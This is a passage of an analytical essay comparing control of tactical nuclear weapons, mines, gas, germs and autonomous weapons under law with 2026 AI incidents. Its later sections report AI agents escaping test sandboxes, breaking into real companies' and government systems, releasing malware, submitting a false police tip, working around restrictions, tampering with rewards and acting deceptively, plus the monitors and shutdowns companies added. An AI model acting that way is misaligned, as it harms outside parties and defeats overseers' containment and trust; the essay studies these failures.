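The weapons that the United States kept help show its motives. Gorbachev proposed that both sides also move all air-delivered tactical weapons into central storage. Washington refused because that would have meant removing its last nuclear bombs from Europe, and most allies wanted some to stay. The Joint Chiefs were prepared to eliminate every naval tactical weapon, but civilians in the Pentagon insisted on keeping cruise missile warheads in storage. Fear that the Soviet Union would lose control of its weapons explains the timing of Bush's offer and why he asked Moscow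 to respond, but how much he gave up depended mainly on which weapons the United States and its allies still wanted.

### Promises that nobody could check

Under this method, known as reciprocal unilateral steps, one government acts on its own and invites another to match it, without negotiating or signing anything. Its main advantage is speed. START had taken nine years to negotiate, whereas the first of these initiatives took less than a month to prepare and needed no Senate vote. The United States had removed its tactical nuclear weapons from South Korea and from ships and submarines by mid-1992 at the latest. The Soviet tactical weapons in Ukraine and Belarus had gone to Russia by that spring.

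Destroying the weapons took much longer than withdrawing them. The United States had only one plant for dismantling warheads and did not finish until 2003. Sokov and Potter think Russia finished around 2007.

Like Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons, the initiatives had no inspections, and neither side said how many weapons it was starting with. Gorbachev proposed negotiations on a binding treaty with verification, but the United States was not ready for them, and then the Soviet Union broke up. At first the two governments sent each other detailed reports, but the Russian reports became less and less informative, and eventually the exchange stopped.

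The United States and Russia also disagreed about what they had promised. Many Americans assumed that "central storage" meant depots far from the ships and aircraft that would use the warheads. For Russia it meant any site run by the Defence Ministry's nuclear custody department, even one on a naval base. Storing warheads at these sites may still have improved custody, because a specialist department was responsible for them instead of the fleet. But it added much less to the time Russia would need to put them back on ships than distant depots would have. In 2007 the head of the department said publicly that Russia could put them back if necessary.

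In 2004 Russia announced that it had cut the tactical arsenal it inherited from the Soviet Union by 75%. Without a starting figure, the percentage doesn't show how many warheads remained. The cut would have left 3,750 from an arsenal of 15,000, or 5,500 from one of 22,000. Six months later a Foreign Ministry official described the initiatives as a goodwill gesture and not an obligation. In 2018 the ministry said that they remained "fully relevant".

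Sokov and Potter call the initiatives a success, as do the people Koch interviewed. They are right that the initiatives achieved their main purpose, which was to get dispersed warheads under secure control quickly. Negotiating verification would have delayed that, leaving warheads at risk of theft for longer. The lack of verification has mattered more since then, because when relations soured there were no inspectors, agreed numbers or legal limits to build on.

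### Tactical nuclear weapons today

The two arsenals are still far smaller than in 1991. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that Russia had roughly 1,500 tactical warheads and the United States about 200, half of them bombs at bases in Europe. Russia relies on tactical weapons more than it did in the 1990s because it expects NATO's conventional forces to be stronger than its own. The United States once relied on them for much the same reason.

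Russia has also begun to reverse the geographical part of the withdrawal. In March 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, and that June he said the first warheads had arrived. If so, they arrived 31 years after the last Soviet tactical warheads left. Satellite images show a new depot near the Belarusian town of Asipovichy, but cannot show whether it holds warheads. Russia says its own troops keep custody of the warheads.

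In 2023, about a week after Putin said the warheads had arrived, the Wagner mercenary group mutinied and sent an armed column towards Moscow. American officials said they saw no sign that nuclear weapons were at risk. A failed coup had helped persuade Soviet leaders to destroy tactical warheads in 1991, but Russia went ahead with sending warheads abroad after the Wagner mutiny. The Russian state had survived intact, and by then its leaders again saw a use for the weapons.

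The United States is preparing to reverse part of its own withdrawal. The nuclear cruise missiles that the navy put into storage never went back to sea, and in 2010 the Obama administration decided to retire them. In 2018 the first Trump administration proposed a new one, partly in response to Russia's tactical arsenal. Joe Biden tried to cancel it, but Congress kept funding it and in 2023 passed a law requiring the navy to have it ready by 2034. The navy expects to put it on attack submarines, which have carried no nuclear weapons since 1992. Bush's promise was never legally binding, so a later president can drop it.

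## The law against weapons whose effects cannot be limited

Nixon, Bush and Gorbachev each decided for themselves whether their country had enough control over a weapon to keep it. International law also sets a minimum level of control. Governments wrote an early version of this rule in 1907 for naval mines, which nobody steers.

### Sea mines

An automatic contact mine explodes when a ship touches it, whoever owns the ship. At The Hague in 1907, governments agreed that they could not ban these mines, so they restricted them to protect peaceful shipping. The convention, in the English text published by the U.S. State Department, requires a mine without an anchor to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it stops controlling it, an anchored mine as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo once it has missed.

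Few later rules address loss of control as directly as these, which apply from the moment control ends, no matter whose ship is in danger. A navy that laid a faulty mine would break them even if the mine threatened only its own fleet.

The rest of the convention was looser. Navies only had to do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless within a limited time, and could delay warning shipowners about unwatched minefields until military needs allowed. They could not mine an enemy's ports solely to stop merchant ships, but could do so if they could name a second purpose. Countries whose mines did not meet the standard promised to convert them, but the convention set no deadline.

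The convention also applied only in wars where every country fighting had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the convention's history, reports that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since and does not cover modern mines that go off without contact. The study still concludes that the convention influenced customary law, which binds states through general practice rather than by treaty.

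### Article 51(4)

Seventy years later, governments wrote a general rule into Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(4) forbids indiscriminate attacks, which it defines as attacks that

- (a) have no specific military objective as their target;
- (b) use a weapon or method that nobody can direct at such an objective; or
- (c) use a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the protocol requires,

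and that are therefore liable to strike military targets and civilians without distinction.

A crew that shells a town at random breaks clause (a), even if its gun is accurate. Clause (b) covers a rocket that might land anywhere within several miles of a barracks in the middle of a city. Clause (c) covers a disease that a pilot drops precisely on the barracks but that then spreads to nearby houses. Better guidance would let the rocket hit the barracks, but it would not stop the disease from spreading.

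Clause (c) is the hardest to apply because the limits it mentions come from other rules. One of those rules forbids civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so the law allows some. In *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, part of a study of customary law, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) admits that the clause "begs the question" of what the limits are. Based on how states have applied the clause, the ICRC thinks it covers weapons whose effects nobody can control in time and space.

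Governments adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it, arguing that the paragraph's complexity would hamper a country defending itself against invasion, but later joined the protocol without a reservation on this point. The United States has never joined, though its military manuals and official statements use the definition. The ICRC found no government that officially disputes the definition, so it treats it as binding on every state, in civil wars as well as wars between countries. This matters for a war like Syria's because the companion treaty on civil wars contains no such definition.

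States have been less willing to write clause (c) into treaties on particular weapons. The 1980 and 1996 rules on mines repeat the first two clauses but leave out the third, although an old minefield is one of the best examples of a weapon whose effects have no time limit. Instead, the rules deal with persistence through specific requirements, such as fences and timers.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

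Under Article 36 of the same protocol, a government studying, developing or buying a new weapon must determine, before adopting it, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that the reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, and must review the weapon again if a modification changes how it works or what it does.

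Each government reviews its own weapons, and the article does not require it to publish the result. The reviewer also depends on the testers' reports. A lawyer who reviewed the American Gator mine would have had to rely on the Pentagon's figures for its timers, and the duds in Kuwait later made those figures hard to believe.

### Disease, gas and mines

A contagious disease used as a weapon is the clearest breach of this rule. A pilot can drop it on an airfield, which meets the requirement that a weapon can be aimed, but infected people then carry it wherever they go. The ICRC's study uses biological weapons as its example of effects that escape the user's control, citing a US Air Force manual.

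Anthrax is a less clear case because it does not pass from person to person. But the wind can carry its spores a long way, as it did at Sverdlovsk, and no commander could confine the effects over inhabited land, though one might over open ocean. Lawyers do not have to settle the question, because the Biological Weapons Convention bans all biological weapons.

Whether drifting gas is indiscriminate depends even more on where it is used. Where the wind was good at Loos, the cloud drifted into the German trenches as planned and reached soldiers. Gas shells are easier to aim than a cloud. Article 51(4) alone would allow some uses of gas on a battlefield with no civilians, but the gas treaties ban those uses too.

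A soldier who lays a mine cannot control who steps on it. The effects of a fenced, guarded and recorded minefield might count as limited for as long as the guards stay, but those of an unmarked mine on a footpath never do. In 1997 most governments stopped trying to distinguish between such cases and banned all anti-personnel mines. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, allowed an engineering fix of the kind most governments had refused for mines. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten bomblets if each one seeks a single target and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically.

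### Nuclear weapons before the Court

In the mid-1990s the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court answered in *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). This is an advisory opinion, so it is not binding, but lawyers often cite it.

The Court held that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. It also found that nobody can contain the destructive power of nuclear weapons in space or time, which is almost a paraphrase of clause (c). A ban seems to follow directly from these two findings.

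Britain argued that the legality of nuclear weapons depended on how they were used. A small one fired at warships on the high seas, or at troops in a thinly populated area, might kill comparatively few civilians. The Court replied that no government had said exactly when such a limited use would be justified, supposing it were feasible, or shown that it would not escalate to larger weapons. But the Court also said it lacked the facts to conclude that every possible use would be illegal.

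The International Court of Justice decided that using nuclear weapons would "generally" violate the law of war, but that it could not say whether this was true in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, carried the decision with his casting vote. Three of the seven judges who voted against it thought nuclear weapons were illegal in every case.

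The Court evidently left room for a possible exception because of two considerations it mentioned, every state's right to survival and the long practice of deterrence. The exception has nothing to do with control, since fallout is no easier to confine when the country using the bomb is about to be destroyed. Governments have likewise given up the uncontrollable weapons they could spare but kept the ones they thought they might need to survive.

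### Harm the rule does not cover

Article 51(4) protects civilians, so a weapon that endangers only its user's own troops does not breach it, even if the user cannot control the weapon at all. The protocol defines an attack as violence against the adversary, so gas does not breach the rule when it blows back into the trench it came from. The injuries that British gas caused to British soldiers at Loos would not have made that attack indiscriminate under the 1977 rule. American commanders in 1991 feared that their older mines would harm their own men, but the law gave them no reason to leave the mines in storage for that reason alone.

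Accidents and thefts also fall outside the rule. The Sverdlovsk leak killed dozens of civilians, but nobody was attacking them, and someone who steals a warhead has not yet attacked anyone. The matching customary rule on weapons, quoted in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, prohibits the use of indiscriminate weapons. It does not require states to destroy their stockpiles, a step Nixon took.

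The law and self-interest therefore protect different people. Even without a treaty, a government has reason to be cautious with a weapon that could harm its own side. Civilians on the other side need the law most, because their attackers' self-interest did little to protect them in Iraq or Syria.

### Bad weapons or bad uses

Lawyers disagree about whether the rule makes some weapons illegal in themselves or only forbids certain ways of using them. The ICRC holds that a weapon is illegal in itself if its normal or expected use cannot comply with the law, and that any other weapon is illegal only when someone uses it indiscriminately.

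Against this, one can argue that almost every weapon has some lawful use, so the law should judge each attack rather than the weapon itself. Britain's example of a strike on a warship on the high seas is the model case. Much then depends on what counts as normal use, and the government that owns the weapon has the most say in that. A government that declares it would fire the weapon only at ships can expect a more lenient judgment than one that plans to use it on cities.

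The ICRC's study of customary law derives the ban on indiscriminate weapons from the clause about aim, while its 2026 paper cites both aim and effects. This slight difference could matter for a weapon that users can aim but whose effects they cannot limit.

The dispute is partly about evidence. Townley observes in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards* that outside critics often cannot see an army's targeting data, so they tend to judge an attack by its effects or assert that the weapon was inherently unlawful. A critic who can call the weapon itself illegal does not have to prove what the officer knew. Governments hold the targeting data, so they have the opposite incentive.

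States have mostly dealt with such weapons one at a time, through separate treaties on gas, germs, mines and cluster munitions. Some of these treaties were needed anyway, since the general rule does not ban possession and the Geneva Protocol is half a century older than Article 51. But the long campaign over landmines suggests that governments did not all agree that the general rule already outlawed them.

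### Autonomous weapons

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention after someone switches it on. It compares what its sensors detect with a general description of a target, such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The user does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. A landmine is a crude autonomous weapon by this definition. Militaries mostly use the more advanced ones against missiles, radars and warships, in situations where there are no civilians and an operator can intervene.

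The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can adequately understand, predict or explain. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons to certain targets, areas and periods, keep them away from civilians, and require that a human can switch them off. A weapon without an off switch would have to destroy or disable itself, with a backup in case that failed. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines similarly required drifting mines to become harmless after their users lost control of them.

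The ICRC argues for banning unpredictable weapons because an officer who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot direct it at a military objective, so using it amounts to firing blind. The problem is worse if the weapon keeps learning after launch, because its behaviour may no longer match what the reviewers approved. The ICRC also worries about swarms, because people can predict how the machines will react to one another only as probabilities. It concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

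A weapon is not unlawful merely because its effects are probabilistic. Artillery shells scatter too, and they are lawful because gunners know how widely. The better argument against AI weapons is that nobody knows how likely they are to err in unfamiliar conditions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe. It may do worse in the tropics, because its makers will have tuned it to the places where they tested it. A reviewer with measurements only from Europe could do little more than guess how the system would perform elsewhere.

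An unpredictable weapon can still have limited effects. A drone released far out at sea with an hour's fuel cannot reach a town, however strangely it behaves. Limits on where such weapons operate and for how long would remove much of the danger to civilians, and a government could accept those limits while opposing a ban.

Governments also disagree about which weapons they are discussing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report complaints that the American definition is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition covers only machines that expand their own abilities beyond what humans expect, which excludes nearly everything armies own. The researchers would rather regulate weapons that need machine learning to work and that help decide when to use force.

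The ICRC also argues for acting early, saying the most successful bans came before armies had used the weapon, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in the 1990s. No army depended on either weapon, which must have made them easier to give up. It is already late to do the same for autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite the Lancet, a Russian attack drone that can reportedly pick its own targets and that Russia has used widely in Ukraine.

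### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also produced the 1996 rules on mines. It has 128 members, and any of them can block a decision. The members met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty, and finished before dawn on 21 November.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. In October, Ireland had also led 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, in calling for 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). More than 100 states favoured some kind of new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which also relies on the Guardian.

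The United States preferred to let each state impose its own controls under existing law. It asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines (Stanciuc, 2026, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*). Two European diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. By then France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". Both were asking for less than they had in October. Russia opposed formal negotiations altogether. It blocked the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, so the delegates carried on informally.

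The states that prefer existing law have a reasonable point, because it already forbids weapons that nobody can aim or limit. The ICRC replies that governments disagree about what that law requires of autonomous weapons, and that a treaty would settle the question. The long argument over bad weapons and bad uses suggests the ICRC is right. If the objecting governments believed the law already ruled out unpredictable weapons, they would give up little by accepting a treaty that said so. They may fear that a loose definition would cover the air-defence guns they have relied on for decades, or they may want to avoid new limits on what they can do.

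*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and a new passage suggested that the protocol would mostly clarify existing law. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both had been removed. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that supporters of a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

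The members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with a group of experts to report in 2028, but did not commit to a binding treaty. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement", although the UN Secretary-General had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

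Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but the evidence against Russia is stronger. Nobody can tell whether the United States would have blocked a mandate on its own, because it never had to decide while Russia was objecting.

Løvold thinks supporters of a treaty will now have to pursue it elsewhere, as landmine campaigners did after 1996. With more than 100 states in favour, they could probably get one. It would almost certainly start without Russia, and probably without the United States, Israel and Turkey, all of which already make weapons that use AI to find or choose targets.

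## How governments and developers have treated AI agents that exceed their instructions

The Geneva talks were about weapons, but most of the AI agents known to have got out of control in 2026 were civilian software that companies were still testing or training. OpenAI, maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, both found that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Each paused part of its work, fixed what it could and resumed, usually within weeks. Meanwhile, the American military was trying to adopt AI faster.

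### Break-ins during tests

Both companies test how well their models can hack, and they try to confine the tests to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from a sandbox during a test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that in late September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still calling it the most severe event the company had seen.

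The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. By the end of July it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three incidents, PBS reported. In August it found a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, so it could reach outside systems without breaking out of the test environment. It was supposed to attack a fictional target but attacked real ones. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, copied its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software,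 which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and Anthropic discovered the incidents only when it searched the records months later.

A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, broke into unrelated accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real. This was partly luck, since the model usually carried on with the attack when Anthropic re-ran it from earlier points in the same exercise.

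In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In September it changed its diagnosis to misalignment, because it now thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been willing to risk harm to finish the exercise. It re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

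Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended, and that is probably right. But locks are enough to secure a warhead partly because it cannot look for a way out. OpenAI's models had just found one, so better isolation alone may not be enough to control AI agents.

Google had a similar incident in May, when its Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies during a security test. Google says the model stopped each time. Google disclosed the incident only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). There may therefore be other cases that companies have not disclosed.

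### The false police tip

In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a second group of incidents, which did less harm but mostly came from more ordinary work. Models ran commands on other people's servers, worked around restrictions on data, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies, and the company briefed the White House.

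In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide. On 18 July the model was inventing tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page, on a site for tips to the Philadelphia police, described the homicide. The model filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police in the second week of October. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. The tip had never reached an investigator, so the spam filter, which was not Anthropic's, had prevented most of the harm.

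It is debatable whether the model exceeded its instructions. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out forms. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example text and not trying to mislead anyone. Still, nobody at the company wanted a false murder tip, so this was a failure of alignment even if the model broke no explicit rule. A rule against forms would have prevented it, but someone would have had to foresee the problem, and the model was choosing its own tasks on pages nobody had picked.

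Anthropic describes most of the other cases as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. One model could not reach a scientific tool it needed on a university's website, so it got into the university's server. Another was helping a researcher with a statistics project and queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. The company calls the real-world impact minimal, which seems fair. But in September it had considered the behaviour in the hacking incidents unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to attack anything, and a month later it reported similar but milder behaviour in a scientific analysis and a statistics project.

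### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first slowdown on 18 August. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. The pause covered its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

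OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the decision to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Loss of control was therefore only part of the case for slowing down, because a model that good at hacking would be dangerous even if it did exactly what its user wanted.

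The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. OpenAI was training an agent to search a stored copy of the web without access to the live internet, but the agent found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case, its argument that the training was safe, had assumed that the model could not get online and that monitoring would detect it if it did. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch also failed.

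OpenAI stopped that training run. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. Some had found access keys at the Department of Education, though they collected only public information. Others had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to. Hours later the company announced that it was pausing all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

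OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, this time with no internet access for its most advanced models. The episode had lasted 11 days, and the general pause about six. Three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI had evidently restarted before it had found every gap, though a company that waited until nobody could find another might never restart. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, so the incidents that made the news were a small sample.

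OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the new arrangements. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely once staff begin to use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment when it releases them. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and OpenAI can halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order. The Claude agents worked for at least ten hours, so a stop that quick would have prevented most of the damage if anyone had been watching, though software can still do a good deal in 35 seconds.

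### Anthropic's repairs

Anthropic also paused some of its work after the July incidents. It stopped its hacking tests and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Most of this work had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By then the company had added a monitor that blocks a model's action if the model appears to be trying to escape, and had asked outside testers to keep hacking exercises offline by default.

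In October Anthropic went further and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) says the cut-off will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents. Anthropic set a narrower condition, requiring that its monitoring reliably catch behaviour like the cases it had reported. The cut-off did not affect its customers' agents.

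Containment does not change what a model is inclined to do, so Anthropic also looked at training. Some of its reinforcement learning exercises are faulty, so a model can earn the reward only by cheating. In April, before most of these incidents came to light, the company froze changes to its exercises for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for this and other problems.

Its researchers then deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems, and it tampered with its own rewards. Before the extra training, it had not gone nearly as far. This is good evidence that faulty exercises can produce such behaviour, but weaker evidence that they caused the incidents. Anthropic's later investigation found no single root cause for the reasoning that led Mythos 5 to misbehave.

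In a replica of one of the hacking exercises, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic calls the newer models' rates concerning, though it is unsure how well a replica predicts real-world behaviour. It still uses both as production models and relies on other safeguards to block harmful actions.

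### The model OpenAI shelved

The nearest thing to a renunciation came in late September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The newspaper reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

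OpenAI gave up a product it had spent a great deal to build, citing poor control, although no accident had forced it to. But it had a substitute almost ready, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, so the company lost only weeks of sales and kept its place in the market. The United States similarly gave up landmines without timers once it had mines with timers.

On 24 November the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep the most advanced models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The year's incidents support this, since most of them happened while companies were testing, training or using models themselves.

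So far the companies have responded to loss of control much as armies responded to drifting gas after 1915, by stopping briefly and improving the equipment. The Soviet government responded similarly to the leak at Sverdlovsk by moving the anthrax work elsewhere. The AI companies have been far more open than the Soviet Union was, and they lost time to competitors by pausing. But they intended each pause to be temporary, and neither company has given up building agents.

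Both companies say they would slow down more if others did too. Anthropic wants the industry to adopt, as soon as possible, a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. OpenAI has promised to argue for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Both have paused alone, at least for short periods, which makes their support more believable, even though it is easy to support a limit that does not yet exist and a company can indefinitely use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse not to slow down.

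### The Pentagon and "imperfect alignment"

In January 2026, Pete Hegseth's memo *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". It called for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and for contracts that allowed any lawful use. One of its projects was to develop agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

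In his memo, Hegseth accepts the risk that AI might fail to do what commanders intend, as Haig accepted the risk of releasing gas in a doubtful wind at Loos because the battle could not wait. Hegseth issued the memo months before the Hugging Face attack, but worries about alignment were already familiar enough for him to mention them and set them aside.

The contract terms led to a public dispute with Anthropic, whose models the Pentagon was using on classified networks. The company would not allow them to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power such weapons. He did not object to the weapons in principle. He thought they might prove critical to national defence and offered to help make them more reliable.

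The Pentagon answered that it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier could not set limits on lawful military operations. The Pentagon has a point, since most people would want an elected government to decide how the army fights, and a company can be wrong about its own product. But the developer probably knows better than anyone how often the product fails, and excluding uses the Pentagon did not plan would have had little effect on its operations in the short run.

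On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

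In this dispute the maker of the technology refused to allow a military use because the technology was poorly controlled, and the government that would have used it objected. This did not happen in any of the earlier cases. With gas, germs and mines, the doubts that influenced decisions came from officers, officials, scientists or campaigners, and manufacturers had little say. The Pentagon was able to punish Anthropic partly because other companies sold similar models.

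### What governments have asked for

The American government has asked more of developers since the summer, mostly through voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed a set of these called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor might have noticed the false police tip sooner, but these deadlines do not require a company to withdraw a model that its auditors object to.

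The US government can act more forcefully. By the end of July, PBS had reported in a headline that Anthropic had disabled a new model after a White House security directive. This may be the closest a government has come to making a developer give up a model. But it is weak evidence of concern about loss of control, because a security directive could just as easily be about theft or misuse.

In August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that an agent, Mythos 5, had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during a hacking test for which the institute had deliberately connected it. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of incidents and independent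 checks. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British law, so for now the call is not binding, even on British companies.

China's government has been making similar statements for longer. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that developers should ensure AI always remains under human control, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leaders that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable. "Controllable" has a broad meaning in Chinese policy. Officials also use it for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, and Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold socialist values. The statements make clear that the party wants to be in charge of AI, but they give less indication of what it would do with a useful agent that sometimes ignored its instructions.

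The most specific commitment between the United States and China dates from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so the promise was easy to make. In September 2026 Xi and Trump agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and to coordinate efforts to keep it safe. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

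## Faults that show at once and faults that stay hidden

A government can react to a loss of control only once it knows about it, and with the older weapons the delay varied widely. At Loos, officers could see within minutes that gas was drifting into their own trenches. With mines, the problem took years to become clear. After anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk, officials blamed the outbreak on bad meat for more than a decade.

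The two long delays had different causes. Mines did little visible harm at first because the harm built up slowly. At Sverdlovsk people were dying within days, and the officers in charge of the plant must have known why, but they kept it secret. The Soviet leaders who decided the programme's future could see the fault about as easily as a British officer could see drifting gas, but they kept the weapon. Everyone else learned of the fault only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

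A visible fault is a failure of control that users can see in tests or early use. A latent fault appears only later or under other conditions. The timers on American self-destructing mines had a latent fault, since they worked almost perfectly on proving grounds but much less well in the sand of Kuwait. Concealment is a separate problem, because people can hide either kind of fault once they have found it. Inspectors and defectors can expose a fault that an organisation is hiding, but finding one that nobody has seen yet requires testing under the right conditions.

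An army has no reason to give up a weapon that has passed every test. It buys more, trains with them and retires whatever it used before. If a hidden fault appears ten years later, the army may no longer have a substitute, and giving up the weapon will be much harder than it would have been at the start.

AI agents have also failed without anyone noticing. In 2026 Anthropic discovered break-ins by its own models months after they happened. Nobody had hidden them, and the fault was not latent, because anyone who searched Anthropic's existing records could have found the evidence.

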